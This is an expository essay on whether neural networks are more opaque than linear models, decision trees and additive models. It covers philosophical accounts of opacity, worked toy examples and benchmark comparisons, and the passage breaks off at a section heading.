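# Are neural networks harder to interpret than other learned models, and how can opacity be assessed?

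## The models being compared and the two ways of examining them

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. It is one kind of learned model, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs and whose details a computer fits to data. In an ordinary program, a person would write those details. Linear models and decision trees are also learned models, and any of the three can do a job such as predicting from a loan application whether the borrower will repay. Neural networks have a reputation for being the kind that nobody can understand.

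Many people believe that a person can look at a linear model or a decision tree and see why it produced a given output, whereas a neural network is a "black box" that reveals only its inputs and outputs. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which describes a US Department of Defense research programme, Gunning and Aha (2019) chart performance against explainability. They write that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate. They call the chart "notional", so it is an illustration rather than a plot of measurements. Their list of opaque models also includes random forests and probabilistic graphical models, which are not neural networks. The post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* claims that many people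 are wrong to think models based on logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret and neural networks are not.

Opacity is the difficulty a given person or program has in answering a given question about how a model produces its outputs. To assess whether neural networks are more opaque than other learned models, an assessor first has to specify the person or program and the question. The assessor then needs another learned model to compare with the network on the same task, and has to find out whether a simpler model performs as well. Sometimes none does, and the comparison has to take a different form. The next step is to measure how well people can follow each model, how much work a program must do to answer questions about it, how readable the network's parts are, and whether researchers can recover the computation those parts carry out. A more practical test is whether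 people who examine the model find its faults. Finally, someone has to decide how much the remaining opacity should count.

### Training, parameters and input variables

Suppose a bank has records of past loans that show each applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the borrower repaid. A model should predict repayment, the output, from income and loan size, the input variables. Much of the literature calls input variables "features", which can be confusing because patterns inside a neural network are also called features.

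Training is the search for a rule that fits such records. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how it works for a neural network. The designer first chooses a family of functions that share one structure and differ only in certain numbers, the parameters. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome, for instance by squaring the difference. Starting from some initial values, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the training records. The designer then tests the result on records held back from training and, if it does badly, changes the settings and trains again.

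Nobody chooses the final weights of a trained neural network. In the early days of artificial neural networks, though, McCulloch and Pitts set every connection in their small networks by hand to compute logical functions, and anyone who knew the scheme could tell what each number was for. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes those networks as a case where the weights themselves let people understand how the model worked. But nobody chooses the coefficients of a linear model either, so the lack of a human author can't be the only thing that is supposed to set networks apart.

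Stein and Raidl also distinguish between understanding the finished function and understanding the training that produced it. Even designers with full access to the training process may not understand why it went as it did. The common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than other learned models is about the finished function.

### The kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each input variable by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. If the task calls for a yes or a no, the model compares the sum with a threshold. A person can calculate what one variable contributed to an output by multiplying its value by its weight. Statisticians were using linear regression at the beginning of the 19th century, according to the *Introduction* to Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025).

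A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input variables (such as "is income above 30,000?"), with an answer at the end of every branch. The training algorithm builds the tree by repeatedly splitting the data. Each case follows only one path through the tree, and a person can list the tests along it.

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their outputs by vote or average. Boosted trees train one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Practitioners don't usually count boosted trees as interpretable, but the textbook's chapter *Methods Overview* describes how changing one setting can make them easier to interpret. If the designer limits each tree to a single test, the ensemble reduces to something close to a sum of curves, one for each input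 variable, which a person can plot and look at.

A probabilistic graphical model is a diagram of variables, with a line or arrow wherever one depends directly on another and numbers that give the strength of each dependence. In a well-known example, which the post on deep learning systems reproduces, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model supports reasoning in several directions, such as from the season to the probability of a slippery pavement, or from a wet pavement to the probability that it rained.

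The units in a neural network are usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The tutorial *Neuron Interpretation* works through a small example with no bias and inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 outputs 0.67. A unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a total of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. A large language model repeats this simple arithmetic with billions of weights.

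### One function in three forms

Take four yes/no inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. As a linear rule, the function is

3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4,

and the answer is "yes" whenever the inequality holds.

A decision tree for the same function tests *a* first. If *a* is 1, the tree tests *b*, *c* and *d* in order, returning "yes" at the first 1 and "no" if all three are 0. If *a* is 0, it tests them in the same order but returns "no" at the first 0 and "yes" only if all three are 1. The full tree has seven tests and eight end points, and its longest path has four tests.

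As a network it needs one ReLU unit:

*h* = ReLU(3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* − 3), with the answer "yes" when *h* is above zero.

The weighted sum is always a whole number, so it exceeds 3 exactly when it is at least 4. A few inputs followed through all three forms:

| *a, b, c, d* | Weighted sum | Path through the tree | *h* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | *a*=1, *b*=0, *c*=0, *d*=0 | 0 | no |
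| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | *a*=1, *b*=0, *c*=0, *d*=1 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | *a*=0, *b*=1, *c*=1, *d*=0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | *a*=0, *b*=1, *c*=1, *d*=1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | *a*=1, *b*=1 | 4 | yes |

The three forms agree on all sixteen possible inputs, but a reader gets different things from them. Swapping the values of *b* and *c* never changes the answer, because any one of *b*, *c* and *d* is enough for "yes" when *a* is 1, and all three are necessary when *a* is 0. Someone who looks at the linear rule will probably miss this and conclude that *b* counts for twice as much as *c*, because its weight is 2 and not 1. (The rule 2*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 3, which gives *b* and *c* equal weights, produces the same sixteen answers.) The tree makes it easier to see that *b* and *c* are interchangeable, but it needs seven tests where the linear rule needs one line, and for rules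 of this type the number of tests can grow very fast as variables are added.

The network here is about as easy to read as the linear rule because it contains the same sum. This is little evidence of how easy it is to read networks used in practice, where thousands of units take their inputs from thousands of others.

### Reading a model and analysing it with a program

There are two ways to settle a question such as whether *b* matters more than *c*. In human inspection, a person looks at the model as a formula, a diagram or a table of weights, and works out the answer. In automated analysis, a program runs the model or processes its contents, and the person reads only the result. For example, a program could run the model on all sixteen inputs, swap *b* and *c* in each, and report that no output changed. It would work the same way for all three forms.

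The reader in the first case does not have to be human. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a language model that receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper compares this task to reading a program instead of watching a computation. For the common belief, though, the human reader matters most.

Automated methods differ in how much of the model they use. Some only query it, choosing inputs and recording outputs. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values of one input variable across the data set and measures how much the model's error rises. Molnar explains that such methods ignore the model's internals, so an analyst can replace a tree ensemble with a neural network and still use the same method.

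A program can query a model on every combination of four yes/no inputs, but not of a hundred, which have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Queries also can't identify a model's mechanism, so none would show whether the sixteen answers above came from the sum, the tree or the ReLU unit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves a stronger version of this point with two systems whose outputs follow the same law at a chosen delay. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, and the other is a chain that runs only forwards. The recurrent network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how far a system works as an integrated whole and the chain scores zero, yet no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart.

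Some questions require looking inside the model, whether a program or a person is examining it, and for a person this is very hard with a network of realistic size. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and Molnar sees "no chance" that people could follow the exact mapping from input to output. But *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) argues that a researcher willing to do the tricky work can read algorithms directly off the weights. The two views are compatible if the researcher studies one part at a time and doesn't try to follow every multiplication.

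A program can easily perform millions of multiplications, and it has unusually good access to the network it examines. The essay lists what an analyst can do with an artificial network that a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. The analyst can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, return to the same units later, and inspect every weight. The analyst can also switch units off or rewrite them. The essay cites experiments in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by disabling units, or made a game-playing agent unable to see one particular enemy while it kept its other skills.

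The one-unit network allows the same kind of experiment. Changing its constant from −3 to −2 switches exactly three of the sixteen answers from "no" to "yes": *a* alone, *b* with *c*, and *b* with *d*. The pair *c* and *d* still gives "no", so the extra weight on *b*, which made no difference before, now affects the answers.

A program can also differentiate a network, which means calculating how fast the output changes as an input or weight changes slightly. The usual training algorithms need these slopes, so tools for computing them already exist. When all four inputs are 1, the slopes of *h* with respect to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 3, 2, 1 and 1. On a larger scale, *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses a trained network's derivatives to construct a linear approximation of it near a chosen input, then calculates which combinations of internal units dominate there.

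Some of this also applies to other models. The essay compares networks with brains, but a program can record and alter every test in a tree ensemble just as exactly. The slopes do distinguish networks from trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it is defined. Linear models also have slopes, but these are the weights, which a person can already see.

An exact calculation can also fail to answer the question someone wanted to ask. When only *d* is 1 in the one-unit network, the total inside the unit is −2, so *h* is zero and so is the slope with respect to every input. Switching *a* from 0 to 1 changes the answer to "yes", even though the zero slope might suggest that *a* is irrelevant. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the same gap in full-scale networks. Researchers know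 the weights and architecture completely, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point, but an understanding of the network "remains elusive". Good access makes it possible for a program to do better than a human reader, but how much better it does depends on the question.

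## Stating the claim: opaque to whom, and for which question

The sentence "neural networks are opaque" is neither true nor false until we specify which network, to whom it is opaque, which question that person wants to answer, and how much time and what tools they have. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) similarly objects that machine learning papers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, and argues that such a claim has no meaning until its author defines it.

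### A template with four blanks

A complete claim has this form:

> The model ___ is opaque to ___ for the question ___, given ___.

The last blank is for time and tools, which include access to the model and its data. Different people will fill in the blanks very differently. According to Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency*, programmers may want to check that a system works correctly, while an auditor may want to know whether it is biased against a minority group and a rejected applicant may want grounds for an appeal. Here are four possible entries:

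| Model | To whom | Question | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network that estimates stroke risk from hospital records | A patient | Would my estimated risk fall if I had lower blood pressure? | A ten-minute appointment and a printout of the result |
| A tree ensemble that accepts or rejects loan applications | A loan officer | Which entries on this form led to the rejection? | Half an hour, and a screen where the officer can change entries and see the new result |
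| A linear model that does the same job | An auditor | Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, does the model reject women more often than men? | A month, the past applications and permission to run the model |
| A neural network that recognises road signs | An engineer | Why does the model miss signs at night? | Several months, all the weights, the training images and analysis software |

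The common belief is a comparison between networks and other models, so an assessor has to fill in the template twice, changing only the first blank, the model. Suppose the hospital replaces its network with a linear model. A patient who has only the printout can't answer the question for either model. A doctor who can rerun the model with a lower blood pressure can get the answer from either one within a minute. But if the printout contains the whole formula and the patient has no way to run it, the patient can answer the question for the linear model with one multiplication, but can't realistically do the calculation for a network with many thousands of weights. The network is more opaque than the linear model only under this last condition.

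The auditor only has to query the model with past applications, so the kind of model makes little difference. The engineer probably has to look inside the network, where the kind of model could matter a great deal.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a model secret, people with access to the model may lack the expertise to read it, or the model may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access can't follow it. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity, but the distinction is still useful because each source has a different remedy. Disclosure helps with secrecy and training helps with lack of expertise, but neither helps much with scale. In the template, secrecy affects the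 entry for tools, and lack of expertise affects the entry for the person. Only scale is a property of the model, so the common belief about neural networks must be about scale.

COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, is opaque to defendants because the company behind it does not disclose the full formula. A defendant can't find out how much an earlier arrest raised the score, however simple the formula may be. Publishing the formula would answer that question if it is a short sum, but would help far less if it were a large neural network. The opacity of COMPAS to defendants is therefore no evidence about whether neural networks are harder to interpret than other models.

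Publication would also leave some questions open. The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses recidivism scores that use the number of prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores inherit that bias. Nobody can detect the bias from the formula or code alone, because it depends on how the data were produced.

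### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science discussed opacity before neural networks became widespread, mainly in connection with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the best-known definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on knowledge of its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

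Under this definition, a process is opaque to someone in particular. The word "relevant" also lets opacity depend on the question being asked, since what counts as relevant varies. In Humphreys's example, one mathematician regards a step in a proof as an important part of the justification, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it.

But the definition is poorly suited to comparing models, because a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. If every multiplication is relevant, a language model with billions of weights and a linear model with a billion inputs are both essentially opaque to every human. Humphreys mentions that partial opacity could be defined but leaves this to the reader.

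Our own brains are also opaque in this sense, since many of their processes are inaccessible to us even when we can track what goes in and what comes out (Crooked Timber, 2026). This matters when the alternative to a network is a person. A loan officer who decides by judgement can give reasons, but Lipton warns that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with accounts that trace opacity to a person's limitations, such as a lack of skill, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. If he is right, the answer to "opaque to whom?" is sometimes "anyone", but a claim of opacity would still need to specify its other parts, including the question.

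### Creel's levels of transparency

Humphreys attributes opacity partly to speed, because simulations run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can examine the code and logs afterwards. The real obstacles are size and complexity. Checking every step could take longer than a lifetime, and someone who checked them all might still not understand how they combine to produce the result.

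She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computational system:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

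A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope. Someone who understood both the algorithm and the code perfectly would miss the resulting errors, because they occur only during the run.

These terms also describe how someone can have full access to a neural network without understanding it. An engineer who can trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, has a kind of structural transparency. If the engineer still can't tell why the network classifies an image correctly, Creel counts this as a lack of functional transparency.

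### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton questions the claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and transparency of the training algorithm.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. Suppose each multiplication takes a person ten seconds. A network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output needs 15 multiplications, which take two and a half minutes. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs nearly 28 hours. As Lipton argued, a linear model can therefore fail this test when a network passes it. Researchers have since tested in experiments how well people simulate models, and others have defined opacity by the work a program must do to answer a question.

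Decision trees complicate this, because there are two ways to measure their size. A full tree with 20 levels contains more than a million tests, but a single prediction uses only 20 of them. A person could easily work out one output and still have no overview of the tree. Creel makes a similar objection to simulatability in general, which is that the one path a person followed may be unusually simple, such as one that immediately produces an error message.

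Lipton concludes that no kind of model is intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact network. He is right, but the comparison doesn't keep the task fixed. A network with three hidden units would rarely be useful on a problem that needs 10,000 inputs. His argument refutes the claim that every network is harder to follow than every linear model, but it doesn't establish which is harder to follow when both do the same task equally well.

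Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of an association. A model can lack decomposability because of its inputs alone. To perform as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs inputs that experts have heavily processed, and readers may not understand them. Networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs may be easier to understand than the linear model's, although their internal units have no ready-made explanation.

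The third kind concerns training. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data, a guarantee that modern deep learning lacks. Lipton accepts that linear models are more transparent than deep networks in this respect.

### Why linear models and small trees count as interpretable

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) asks what people understand when they understand a simple model. He considers only the function as a whole, from all possible inputs to their outputs, and leaves out training and whether the model represents the world accurately.

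A linear model is easy to grasp because of its form. Each input contributes to the output independently, and the contributions add up. A given change in an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so a person who has explored the model around one point knows how it behaves at every other point.

None of this is true of a decision tree, whose behavior in one region of the inputs gives no information about its behavior elsewhere. People understand a tree from the top down, seeing how its tests divide the inputs into regions and reading off the answer for each. Räz therefore treats linear models and trees as separate paradigms of interpretability. He looks for a mathematical property that would make both interpretable and finds none, since small trees in general are neither linear nor smooth, and their outputs need not rise or fall steadily with an input.

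Linear models and decision trees both stop being interpretable when they get too large. A person who understands how linear models work can still lose track of one with too many inputs. A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite data set exactly, however complicated the pattern, so Räz calls only small trees interpretable. A small tree remains easy to grasp even when there are thousands of possible inputs, because a reader can ignore the ones the tree doesn't use.

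Räz lists four things that affect how well people can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the effect of a single input departs from a straight line, and how complex the interactions are. (Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.) Deep networks do badly on all four, since they usually have many inputs and parameters, are highly nonlinear, and capture complicated interactions. This is a better argument for the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than the fact that they are networks. But it describes how people typically use networks, and a tree ensemble with thousands of deep trees would also do badly.

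The list doesn't produce a single score either. A small tree can contain interactions among several inputs and still be easy to read, because they take the form of a sequence of yes/no tests. A regression method called MARS builds its models from ReLU functions, which many neural networks also use. MARS adds up a limited number of these functions, or products of them, and an analyst can group the terms by the inputs they contain. If no term involves more than two inputs, the analyst can plot every group. So ReLU functions alone don't make a model opaque, and their number and the way the model combines them matter more.

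### Weights that change sign

Lipton has another objection to the idea that a linear model's weights are easy to interpret. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The sign can also change when the list of inputs stays the same.

Suppose a bank wants to predict how much a borrower will repay in total. It has two measures of yearly income, the figure *T* on the applicant's tax return and the figure *E* from the employer. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The bank collects two sets of records, in which the incomes are the same and the repayments differ slightly:

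| *T* | *E* | Repaid, first set | Repaid, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| 40 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| 50 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 49.9 |

Minimising the squared errors gives the rule −*T* + 2*E* on the first set and 2*T* − *E* on the second. Each rule fits its set exactly. Both weights change sign between the two rules, but no prediction in the table changes by more than 0.3.

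The reason is that *T* and *E* are almost the same number. Write *E* as *T* + *d*, where *d* is the small difference between them. A model with weights *w* and *v* then becomes

*wT* + *vE* = (*w* + *v*)*T* + *vd*.

The data determine the sum *w* + *v* very well, and it is 1 under both rules. They constrain *v* alone only weakly, because *v* only multiplies *d*, which is never more than 0.1 in size. When *v* drops from 2 to −1 and the sum stays at 1, each prediction changes by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

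A reader may conclude from the first rule that people with higher incomes on their tax returns repay less, and from the second that they repay more, but neither conclusion is reliable. Räz accepts that this sensitivity is a real problem, but he classes it as a problem of understanding the world with the model. The model itself is clear, since if *T* rises by 1 and *E* stays the same, the first rule's prediction falls by exactly 1. Räz and Lipton are answering different questions, and an assessor has to decide which of them goes into the third blank.

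The two rules give different predictions for unusual applicants. If *T* is 30 and *E* is 40, the first rule predicts a repayment of 50 and the second a repayment of 20. A neural network would have the same problem, because no record in either set resembles such an applicant, so any model's prediction would be a guess. In this example, linear models lack an advantage that people often credit to them, but networks have no advantage either.

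### Two common errors

People often switch from one sense of opacity to another in the middle of an argument. Someone might reason that courts should not rely on black boxes like COMPAS, that neural networks are black boxes, and that courts should therefore not rely on neural networks. In the first premise "black box" means that a company keeps the formula secret, and in the second it means that the model is too large to follow. These properties are independent, since a court could publish a network in full or keep a three-line formula secret. Someone might also argue that because training a linear model leads to a unique solution, an applicant will understand why the bank rejected the application. But the applicant may understand nothing if the model's inputs are heavily processed. One can check for such switches by filling in the four blanks for each premise and for the conclusion, and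 seeing whether the entries match.

The other error is to treat knowledge of the training procedure as knowledge of the trained model. A neural network's loss function and the rule for adjusting its weights may fit on one page, but an engineer can understand that page without knowing which function the training found, so it is no basis for saying that the network is no mystery. Creel points out that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns, and that computer scientists use "transparency" for knowledge of either. For example, the same fitting method produced both of the bank's rules, and a person could understand that method completely without knowing whether the weight on *T* is positive or negative.

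## Finding out whether a simpler model does the job as well

Comparing a neural network with a more readable model is fair only if the readable model does the same job about as well. If 90% of a bank's borrowers repay, the rule "every applicant will repay" is right 90% of the time and is as readable as a model can be, but it never picks out a bad loan. Any model that can pick out bad loans may have to be complicated, in which case the network's opacity comes from the task, and any other model that did the task equally well would be opaque too.

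When the readable model performs worse, the comparison measures how much accuracy someone would have to give up for readability, which a hospital may well need to know. But to find out whether networks are more opaque than other learned models, the assessor has to compare models that are equally accurate. Lipton did not do this when comparing a small network with a 10,000-input linear model.

### How to run the comparison

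The assessor divides the records into training, validation and test sets, and uses the same split for every model. The assessor trains the models on the training set, uses the validation set to choose settings and compare candidates, and measures the chosen models on the test set once, at the end. An assessor who picks the best of fifty candidates and reports its validation score will usually overstate its accuracy, because that score was probably due in part to luck on those records.

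Each method also has settings to tune, such as the depth of a tree or the number of layers in a network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that machine learning reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly. She adds that retuning one algorithm can change its accuracy more than switching to another. A simple model therefore needs as much tuning as the network before anyone concludes it performs worse.

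Before looking at any scores, the assessor states a margin, the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as doing the job equally well. Suppose a bank sets the margin at one percentage point and gets these results on 2,000 validation records:

| Model | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 20,000 weights | 86.1% |
| Boosted trees | 400 trees | 86.4% |
| Additive model | 12 curves | 85.8% |
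| Decision tree | 15 tests | 85.3% |
| Linear model | 12 weights | 84.2% |
| Decision tree | 5 tests | 83.9% |

A rival has to reach 85.1%, which rules out the linear model and the five-test tree. The additive model, the larger tree and the boosted trees all qualify, though the boosted trees are not small. There is no clear way to tell whether the additive model's twelve curves are simpler than the larger tree's fifteen tests, so the assessor should keep the smallest qualifying model of each kind and use both as rivals.

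These scores depend partly on chance. If exactly one of the two models is right on 8% of records, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.08/2,000), or 0.63 points. The measured gap of 0.3 points is then compatible with a true gap as large as about 1.5 points, which is outside the margin. With 20,000 records, the largest compatible gap falls to about 0.7 points, and the bank could be fairly confident that the additive model and the network are equally good by its own standard. Many comparisons report "no significant difference" on a few hundred records, which is much weaker evidence of equality than it sounds.

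Accuracy can also be the wrong score when defaults are rare. A score such as F1 is better, because it combines the share of actual defaults that a model catches with the share of its predicted defaults that are correct.

A failed search for a small model doesn't prove that none exists. The usual algorithms build a tree one test at a time and never reconsider earlier choices, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The alternative is to search for the model that minimises

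(fraction of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (size of the model),

where *λ* is the price of each extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a new rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but an algorithm called CORELS did it in under a minute on a set of criminal records from Florida. Bischl (2023) describes a framework that tunes for accuracy and readability together and returns a range of models. It scores readability by how many input variables a model uses, how many of them interact, and how many have effects that change direction.

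### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Many of the strongest readable rivals are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has the form

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub>) = *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *g*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>k</sub>),

where each *g* is a curve that depends on one input variable. If every curve is a straight line, this is a linear model. Suppose the income curve in a loan model has the value 0.5 at an income of 30,000 and 0.8 at 60,000, and the loan curve has the value −0.6 at a loan of 20,000. The model approves when the total is above zero. It rejects the applicant with the lower income, whose total is −0.1, and approves the other, whose total is 0.2. Anyone with the two plots can do this, and can see that the higher income adds 0.3 whatever the size of the loan.

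The same property limits what the model can express. If a longer repayment period makes large loans safer but small loans riskier, an additive model can't represent this. Its curve for repayment period adds the same amount whatever the size of the loan, so if a long period lowers the total for small loans, it lowers the total for large loans too. The usual remedy is to add a few terms that each depend on two variables, which a person can view as coloured grids.

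An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that gets its curves from boosted trees. The training algorithm cycles through the input variables many times, and at each variable it adds a tiny tree that tests only that variable. At the end, it sums the trees for each variable into a single curve made of small steps. It can also rank pairs of variables by how much an interaction would improve the predictions, and add terms for the best few.

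An explainable boosting machine (EBM) may contain thousands of trees and still be readable, because no tree mixes more than two variables. A neural additive model uses small neural networks instead of trees. Each input variable has its own network, so a person can ignore the weights and plot the network's output against that variable. Both kinds of model are readable because each part handles only one or two variables, though five hundred curves would still be too many to study.

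### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In a chart that Gunning and Aha published for DARPA, the most accurate methods are the least explainable. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. She points out that the chart's axes have no units and that it isn't clear which algorithms are being compared. It would be unfair to compare a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She writes that, after sensible preprocessing, there is often no significant difference between deep networks, boosted trees or random forests and much simpler models on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or debt.

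Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and then reprocessing it. Its most accurate models used a small number of meaningful inputs. Being able to read the models improved accuracy here, which a chart based on a fixed data set can't show.

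Another example is the COMPAS score. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin says, its documentation suggests that the model would be readable if the company published it.

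In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes with explanations. An additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize, although the organisers had not expected that anyone could build an interpretable model for the task. Rudin helped create the winning model and gives no scores, so the challenge shows little more than that an interpretable model could compete on one credit data set.

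Rudin also says she has never found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box, despite working on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is extensive, but much of the data in these fields comes in tables.

### Benchmarks on tables

The most direct comparison of networks and additive models is Doohan, Kook and Burke's *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025). It reviewed 143 published papers that tried both on the same real data, 430 data sets in all. Neither kind of model had a consistent advantage on the three performance measures that the papers reported most often. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more input variables, though their advantage narrowed over time.

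An average over 430 data sets can hide large differences on some of them. The review is also limited by what its papers reported, and many left out the size of the network. Where a paper tried several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues recorded the best one, which may favor whichever kind of model the paper's researchers spent more time on.

A benchmark avoids some of this by running every model under one procedure. *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (2022) compared five additive models with six traditional ones. According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, the five included an EBM and a neural additive model, and the six included a random forest, boosted trees and an ordinary layered neural network. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to seven additive models and seven common machine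 learning models on twenty tabular data sets. After an extensive search for good settings, which took 68,500 model runs, it concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

A strict trade-off between readability and accuracy would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate. A few data sets on which an additive model is as accurate as a less readable one are enough to refute that. They don't guarantee the same result on the next data set, so an assessor still needs to run the comparison.

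To study which readable model to choose, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared twelve interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. They ran nine methods on 137 regression tasks (predicting a number) and seven on 79 classification tasks (predicting one of two classes), with four methods used for both. The methods included linear models, decision trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. They split each data set in four ways, each time using half the records for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, and allowed up to 50 tuning attempts. They limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

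The order was clear in regression. EBMs performed best, followed by symbolic regression, additive models built from neural networks, and polynomial regression (a linear model that also receives powers and products of the inputs). Nearest-neighbour prediction, decision trees and plain linear models came behind them. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped too much to give a stable order. Billa and colleagues also trained a model to predict from a data set's properties which method would perform best. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification.

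These results show why the choice of simpler model matters. Someone who compares a network only with linear regression will often find that the regression is much less accurate and blame its readability, when an EBM might have removed much of the gap. For classification, the assessor can't tell in advance which readable model will do best and has to try several.

Billa and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained models on part of the range of outcomes and tested them on the rest. The three leading regression methods still performed best, while polynomial regression and decision trees did relatively worse than before. Two models that perform equally well on a random split may therefore perform differently when a bank starts lending to a different population, so a careful assessor would repeat the comparison on later records or on another branch's customers.

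The benchmark can't show that readable models match neural networks in general, because it compares only models already considered interpretable and leaves out ordinary networks, random forests and standard boosted trees. Billa and colleagues used size as a stand-in for interpretability, counting non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees, and did not ask anyone to read the models. They compared sizes only within each family. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method with only slightly worse predictions, but it took about a hundred times as long. Polynomial regression was more accurate than plain linear regression but had many more terms. So there is a trade-off between accuracy and size within some families of readable models, even if moving from a readable model to a network does not always involve a similar trade-off.

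### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

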